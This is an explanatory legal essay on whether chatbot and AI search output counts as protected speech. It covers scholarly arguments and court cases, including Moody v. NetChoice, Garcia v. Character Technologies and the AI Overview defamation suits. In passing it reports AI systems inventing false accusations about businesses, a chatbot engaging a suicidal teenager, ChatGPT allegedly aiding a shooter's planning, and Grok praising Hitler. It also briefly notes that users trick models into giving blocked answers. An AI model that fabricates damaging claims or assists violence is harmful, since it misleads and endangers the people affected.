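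### Salib's reply

The fullest argument against protection is *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) by Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety. Users keep finding ways to trick models into giving answers that their developers tried to prevent, so Salib thinks safety regulators will need a margin of error, penalising models that explain how to make tear gas or rat poison as well as those that explain nerve agents. He worries that a law that broad could easily fail strict scrutiny if AI output is fully protected speech. He argues that AI output is not fully protected, because no person with First Amendment rights is communicating through it.

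His case against the creators has two parts, and the first is about what they are trying to do. The designer of a political video game wants to convey a message and works to make even the game's random events fit it, while the developers of a large language model want it to be able to "say essentially everything". GPT-4 can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers presumably have no views. Claude might name Paul as its favourite Beatle even if everyone at Anthropic prefers George, and nobody would consider that a malfunction.

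The other part of the argument is technical. A model learns the rules that turn a prompt into an answer by training on hundreds of billions of words. Developers do not write these rules, and people cannot read them well enough to predict the model's answers. Developers can adjust a trained model with human feedback or extra training, but Salib says this instils general values, knowledge or style, not particular messages. He compares it to raising a child. A mother who teaches her daughter to be kind may be pleased to hear her say "I love Aunt Jennifer", but the mother has not said it and may not like Jennifer.

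Salib argues that users are not the speakers either. He asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and the result mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. He says the mistake was not his, because people use these systems to get something they have not already thought of. If he posted the haiku, he would adopt it as his own speech, but the safety laws he has in mind would regulate what a model generates, not what a person later chooses to publish.

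Salib argues that a company cannot claim a chatbot's answer as protected speech if no human being can. He reads the Supreme Court's decisions, including Citizens United, as giving corporations speech rights only so that people do not lose theirs by forming a company. In 2020 the Court held that the foreign affiliates of American organisations had no First Amendment rights. Salib thinks this was because the foreigners who made them up had none to pass on.

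Salib would still limit the government's power to regulate AI output, and he offers two weaker kinds of protection. Output might be something that people have an interest in hearing, even though the speaker has no rights. The government would then need only a genuine and legitimate reason to regulate it. Or output might be a tool for producing speech, like a loudspeaker, in which case courts would apply intermediate scrutiny.

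He discusses search engines through the debate between Benjamin and Wu, and is willing to assume, with Benjamin, that results from a formula written by engineers count as the engineers' speech. In a footnote, however, he notes that search engines were more likely to work this way in 2013. Their algorithms now tend to use rules learned in training, which makes their results more like the output of generative AI. He does not pursue the implication, but under his test, routine Google rankings may already have lost whatever protection they had under the old PageRank formula. Only deliberate interventions, such as the removal of e-ventures' sites, would clearly keep it.

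### How good are the answers?

In a direct reply to Salib, Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that companies guide a model's speech by choosing data, adjusting the model and building in safeguards, much as publishers set a newspaper's editorial direction. Salib's account of corporations exposes a weakness in this comparison, because the reporters who write a newspaper's articles have rights of their own and a model does not.

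The reply is stronger where developers have written down how a model should behave. Volokh and his co-authors had already pointed to Constitutional AI, a method described in 2022 in which researchers give a model a written "constitution" to govern its responses. Suppose a company's rules say that its model must not tell people how to vote, and a state orders it to recommend candidates. Somebody at the company chose that rule, and the order would override the choice much as Florida's right-of-reply law overrode the choices of newspaper editors. Salib's point about general values does not seem to answer this case. His requirement of a particular message also conflicts with Hurley, as Wu's test did, although the speakers in Hurley were people. The argument about creators thus seems strong for the rules a company writes and the answers that follow from them, but weak for the rootworm example.

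Salib objects to the argument about readers on the ground that their rights are weak when the speaker has none. His main authority is Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972). The government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. The Supreme Court agreed that the professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but upheld the refusal because the government had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. Sunstein answers that Mandel was about control of the border. Salib points to Bridges v. Wixon (1945), another immigration case, in which the Court protected a foreign union organiser accused of communist ties. He says the cases differ because the organiser was already in the United States and so had rights as a speaker. He also cites a 1974 decision that let California's prisons refuse journalists face-to-face interviews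 with particular inmates.

This is a clever use of Bridges, but it does not settle the matter, since immigration law has long treated deporting a resident differently from refusing a visa. Courts also tend to defer to the government over borders and prisons. Lamont, which concerned ordinary people receiving their mail, is closer to the situation of someone using a chatbot at home. Salib reads it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, which was part of the problem, but the Court rested its decision on the recipients' rights. Still, the law in Lamont made some mail harder to receive but did not ban it, so the case does not show that a limit on answers about dangerous chemistry must meet strict scrutiny. Sunstein's hypothetical ban on criticising the president is a much easier case, and even Salib's weaker test would require a legitimate reason for it.

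*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the argument from readers' rights. It accepts that the right to listen does not depend on who is speaking, but argues that there must be speech to listen to. Someone may hear a tree fall, but the crash is not speech. On this view, speech requires intention, and a model has none. The best reply is that developers build models to produce sentences people can understand, whereas nobody designs trees to do so. Sunstein uses the example of the Magic Eight Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question. He thinks a law requiring it to answer favourably about the president would be unconstitutional, and it is hard to disagree, although the toy intends nothing.

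*The Mutations of Machine Speech* (Figueroa, 2026) questions whether the speech label should be taken for granted. American courts chose to treat search rankings as expression. In a 2014 case about Google in Spain, the EU's highest court treated them as the processing of personal data, so people can demand the removal of links about themselves. Figueroa attributes the American choice to a Supreme Court ruling in Search King, but a trial court decided that case, so American judges are freer to choose differently for AI than Figueroa suggests.

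### One question, three kinds of answer

Suppose a homeowner asks whether Pellwick Roofing, an invented company, is reliable. A search engine ranks a page of complaints first and Pellwick's own site far below. Google's AI Overview, the summary above the links, reports that customers complain of delays and that the state suspended Pellwick's licence, but the page it links to is about another roofer. A chatbot, giving no sources, recommends choosing someone else because, it falsely claims, Pellwick's owner was convicted of insurance fraud.

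The order of the list is an opinion that nobody can prove false, as in Search King. The statements about the licence and the conviction are factual claims that could be proved false. The chatbot's recommendation sounds like opinion but rests on an invented fact, and opinions that imply false facts lose their protection. Volokh discusses a nearly identical situation, in which an AI gives a false summary about someone the reader is thinking of doing business with. He says showing the summary to one reader is enough publication for libel, and that a general warning about errors would protect the company no more than it would protect a newspaper.

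The list is also a selection of other people's speech, which is what the courts protected in Langdon and Zhang. The Overview is only partly such a selection, because Google's system chooses which pages to link to but writes the sentences itself, and the false sentence appears on none of those pages. The chatbot shows the reader no one else's speech. Its developer selected the training text, but that is a very indirect way of choosing what the chatbot says about a roofer.

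A message that the company chose is harder to find. If a Google employee had pushed Pellwick down the list, the case would look like e-ventures. In the ordinary case, finding such a message depends on Volokh and Falk's view that the ranking expresses its engineers' judgment, and Salib's footnote makes that view less plausible than it was. Nobody at either company had a view about Pellwick's licence or its owner. Wu's exception for content that a search engine produces and endorses might cover the Overview, which Google puts at the top of its own page. But to use the exception, Google would have to claim the false sentence as its own, which would be awkward while Pellwick is suing over it. A written policy against judging local businesses would be a real editorial choice, and a law forcing the Overview to judge them would interfere with it.

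All three answers offer information that the homeowner wants. A state that forbade AI systems to criticise licensed roofers would harm her whether the criticism came in a list, a summary or a conversation, and she would not need to show that anyone at Google had meant the criticism. Her interest supports the companies' defence much less if Pellwick sues, because she wanted to know whether the roofer had lost its licence and the Overview gave her false information.

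## What courts have said about algorithms and chatbots since 2024

Trial judges decided all four search cases, and the Supreme Court did not consider how the First Amendment applies to automated curation until 2024. In Moody v. NetChoice, the US Supreme Court (2024) reviewed two state laws meant to stop online platforms from suppressing their users' posts. The Texas law barred the largest social media platforms from removing, labelling or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. Florida's law barred platforms from banning political candidates or hiding their posts. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) notes that the Florida law also covers search engines. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include YouTube and Meta, challenged both laws alongside another industry association. One appeals court kept Florida's law on hold. Another refused to block the Texas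 law, reasoning that a platform's moderation choices are "not speech".

### Moody v. NetChoice

The Supreme Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was constitutional, because NetChoice had challenged the laws in all their applications and nobody had worked out how they applied to services such as Gmail or Uber. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained to the lower courts how to analyse Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Both companies publish detailed rules about what they disfavour, such as hate speech and vaccine misinformation, and write algorithms to apply those rules. Kagan concluded that when they use the rules to decide what to show and in what order, they make their own expressive choices, like the newspaper in Tornillo and the parade organisers in Hurley. Texas could not override those choices to improve the political balance.

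Kagan gave the search rulings a better foundation by explaining why an online company should count as an editor, which the judge in Langdon never did. She also rejected two objections that critics had raised against protecting search engines. A platform keeps its protection even if it carries nearly everything, and even if no reader would mistake a user's post for the platform's own view. Wu had made the second objection, arguing that nobody treats a page found through Google as something Google said.

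Other parts of the opinion are less helpful to Google. Kagan wrote that governments may protect access to information by enforcing competition laws, and she described the law in the cable case, Turner, as an effort to save local broadcasting rather than to change the mix of views. Furman had left open whether antitrust law can reach search rankings. Kagan's remarks do not settle that question, but they fit poorly with Volokh and Falk's view that no degree of market power could justify interfering with a ranking.

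In a footnote, Kagan also said the decision did not cover feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without any independent standards for content. The removals in e-ventures clearly fall on the protected side of that distinction, because an analyst was enforcing Google's published guidelines. An ordinary ranking that depends partly on predictions of what the user will click is harder to place.

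Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately about harder cases. If people decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the First Amendment protects their decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She also described a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a large language model to work out which posts those are. Barrett asked, but did not answer, whether any person with First Amendment rights has then chosen to exclude a particular view. The owners have chosen something, since they want hateful posts gone, and a newspaper's owner could give an editor the same instruction. But unlike the AI tool, the editor who works out the details has rights of her own. Salib makes the same point about companies whose words no human composed.

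Barrett's question applies even more strongly to chatbots, because her hypothetical tool only sorts what other people have written, while a chatbot's developer also leaves the wording to the model. But some developers write rules for their models that resemble Facebook's published standards. After Moody, a state that ordered a developer to break those rules for the sake of political balance would face much the same First Amendment problem as Texas.

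Barrett said Google Search would need separate analysis, so the protection of a news feed does not automatically extend to it. She also asked whether a platform would keep its protection if executives abroad decided which views it carried, because foreign companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. That question could matter for a Chinese company such as Baidu. Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom argued in a podcast episode, *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, that she was "wholly wrong" and that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI.

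Four of the nine justices thought the Court should not have discussed the feeds at this stage. Justice Samuel Alito called that discussion "nonbinding dicta", remarks that later courts need not follow. The litigation continues in Florida, where the trade groups added a claim limited to websites that curate other people's speech. In May 2025 the trial judge refused to dismiss the revised complaint, in a ruling that NetChoice published as *NetChoice v Moody SB 7072 Court Denying Florida Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

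Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, has since taken up the question in Kagan's footnote. His *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) of 5 August let California enforce a law against giving minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. Google, Meta and TikTok argued that their feeds convey a message, roughly that the user will find these videos interesting. Davila accepted that removing hate speech under written rules is expressive, because it rests on a moral judgment. But he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of the user's own interests, since a company that shows someone cat videos has no opinion about cats. He did not think the companies' goal of maximising engagement expressed anything either. Mike Masnick complains in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) that the ruling relies on a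 footnote and a concurrence that only raised the question. Moody had given Davila no answer to apply, however, and he acknowledged that it left the matter open. *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) adds that the ruling makes lawful videos harder for minors to find. Davila's reasoning would also hurt search engines, because Benjamin defended Google's results as conveying which pages Google considers useful, which is almost the message Davila rejected. The ruling is preliminary. Davila later refused to suspend the law during the companies' appeal, as reported in MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026), and in September they asked the appeals court to block it, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

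### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first prominent ruling on a chatbot's output came in a wrongful-death case. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son killed himself after months of conversation on the app Character.AI with a chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from Game of Thrones. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida. She also sued Google, where the underlying model was first built, according to her complaint.

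The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, in a motion described in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The company argued that courts had regularly thrown out claims blaming films, games and other media for a death. It also argued that a victory for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech, partly because she wanted an order changing how the chatbots worked. Volokh and Sunstein considered this argument about users' rights the strongest. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman also saw a tactical advantage in it, because a company that relies on its users' rights does not have to claim the chatbot's words as its own. It can therefore still deny being their publisher if someone sues for defamation.

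Garcia answered that AI output is not speech unless it reflects a human's intention to communicate. Her lawyers cited an appeals court decision in which the judges doubted that a talking cat named Blackie had free-speech rights. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that the company called this precedent "misplaced". That seems right, since the company was relying on its human users' rights and nobody had claimed that the chatbot had any.

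On 21 May 2025, Conway held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, according to WUFT (2025), a Florida public broadcaster. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", because the company had listed other protected media without explaining how a chatbot resembles them in relevant ways. Courthouse News overstated the ruling when it reported that she had said the company's models "are not speech".

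The two parts of her ruling are consistent, because a right to receive speech is useful only if there is speech to receive. But they exposed a weakness in the argument from users' rights, whose defenders had hoped to avoid the question of who is speaking. Davila later rejected a similar argument from the social media companies, partly because he had found their feeds inexpressive. He also noted that minors could still search for the same videos. That second reason would not apply to chatbot users, because a chatbot's answer does not exist until a user asks for it.

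Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks, rather than "ideas or expressions within the app". Claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices also survived, as did claims that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and aided the company's wrongdoing. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

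Goldman thinks the distinction between the app and its ideas is illusory, because nobody can explain what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He is partly right, since a complaint that the character should have answered a suicidal boy differently is about what the chatbot wrote. But a court can consider whether the company should have checked users' ages without judging any of the chatbot's sentences.

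Other critics objected to Conway's doubt about speech. The free-speech group FIRE argued in a brief that she had broken with a tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media, and Calvert argued in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that she was mistaken. Goldman wrote that words strung together are speech by definition, and that a court may reasonably doubt only who the speaker is. His argument is persuasive in ordinary English, but it again raises Salib's objection that no human speaker can be found. The parties settled out of court, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, so Conway never returned to the question with fuller evidence.

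### When Google writes the answer

Disputes over Google's AI Overviews resemble the search cases more closely, because the same company is defending the same results page. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google for defamation in 2025, saying an Overview had falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026), the political scientist Allison Stanger and the security expert Bruce Schneier write that Google responded that the system merely summarised the web.

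Google could not use the Search King defence here, because anyone can look up whether an attorney general has sued a company. The newspaper comparison does not help Google either. American libel law generally treats someone who repeats a false accusation as if he had made it himself, so a newspaper cannot escape liability by saying it only summarised other newspapers.

Websites can often avoid liability because Section 230 stops courts from treating them as the publisher of other people's content. This protects Google when it links to a page containing a lie. But Congress defined the provider of information as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it, and Google's system writes the sentences in an AI Overview. Google has a reasonable argument for protection when the Overview faithfully condenses a false article, since the falsehood came from somebody else. Its argument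 is much weaker when the false claim appears on none of the source pages, as in the Pellwick Roofing example, because nobody outside Google provided that information.

*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues that if a platform loses Section 230 protection because it has added content of its own, the First Amendment should protect that content as the platform's expression. The firm thinks Davila's ruling casts doubt on that argument. It might, but Davila was considering the arrangement of other people's videos, not text that a company's system composes. Conway's ruling is a more direct threat to the company, which could lose both protections if a court decided that a chatbot's sentences are not speech at all.

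In May 2026, a Munich court provisionally ordered Google to stop showing an AI Overview that falsely accused two publishers of running scams. According to Stanger and Schneier, Google told the court that nobody should trust an AI Overview without checking it. The court nevertheless held Google responsible for its summaries, treating them as Google's own statements rather than other people's content that it merely hosted. The order is not precedent for American courts, since German courts apply neither the First Amendment nor Section 230.

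Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that such rulings will lead AI systems to stop naming businesses they cannot clearly identify, which would deprive readers of true information along with false. American law limits this caution by requiring libel plaintiffs to prove fault as well as falsehood. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discusses the activist Robby Starbuck's libel suit against Google over its AI tools, in which the parties dispute how to prove that Google knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were. Google could win such a case on the question of fault even without a Section 230 defence.

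### xAI and OpenAI

In spring 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged Colorado's AI law, which aims to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. In its complaint, filed in federal court, the company argued that every choice it makes in building its chatbot, Grok, is an expressive act, and that Grok's output is protected speech. These are xAI's arguments, not a court's conclusions. The claim about "every choice" goes well beyond Moody, where Kagan protected decisions based on written standards for content. It also goes further than Volokh and his co-authors, who doubted that all the business decisions behind a publication could count as speech.

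OpenAI has raised the First Amendment as a defense in cases about physical harm. A widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment cannot protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the case was still at an early stage in July 2026. OpenAI also raised the defense when the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued it over his suicide.

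These suits are harder than the AI Overview disputes to compare with the search cases. Advice that helps a gunman may be accurate, so it does not matter whether anyone can prove it false. A judge would have to decide whether the advice is speech and, if so, whether the law may still punish it, as it does when a person knowingly helps someone commit a crime.

### Speech when regulated, a product when sued

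Stanger and Schneier argue that companies call AI output speech when a state tries to regulate it, but blame the machine, the user or the web when it hurts someone. Google told American courts for years that its search results were its own opinion, then described an Overview as only a summary. OpenAI pleaded the First Amendment in the suicide case and argued in the same document that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. xAI calls every choice in building Grok expressive, but when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, the company blamed a code update independent of the model. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that it was not responsible for its customer-service chatbot, which it called a separate legal entity.

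The usual reply, which follows from Volokh's comparison with the New York Times, is that a speaker can be both protected and liable. A company can therefore consistently say that a chatbot's answer is speech and deny having been reckless about a falsehood in it. OpenAI's two arguments are also compatible, because publishers can disclaim accuracy without giving up their rights. Google's statements concerned different things, since the order of a list can be an opinion even if the paragraph above it is not.

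This reply answers much of the charge, but it does not help a company that claims a sentence as its own expression in one court and attributes it to someone else in another. Search engines could take both positions about a ranking, because Section 230 protects services that edit other people's material. A company cannot use that explanation for a false sentence that its own system composed. Air Canada's argument was worse. xAI's explanation is hard to reconcile with its complaint, because updating the code is surely one of the choices that go into building Grok.

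Stanger and Schneier conclude that words no person chose are a product, and that companies should be liable for them unless a human being adopts them. The inconsistency does not prove this, because a court could equally hold a company to its claim of authorship, treat the words as speech, and make the company answer for them as a newspaper would. Wolf River could sue over a false Overview under either approach. The choice would matter more for the widow in Florida, because a newspaper is rarely liable for publishing accurate information that a reader later uses to hurt someone.
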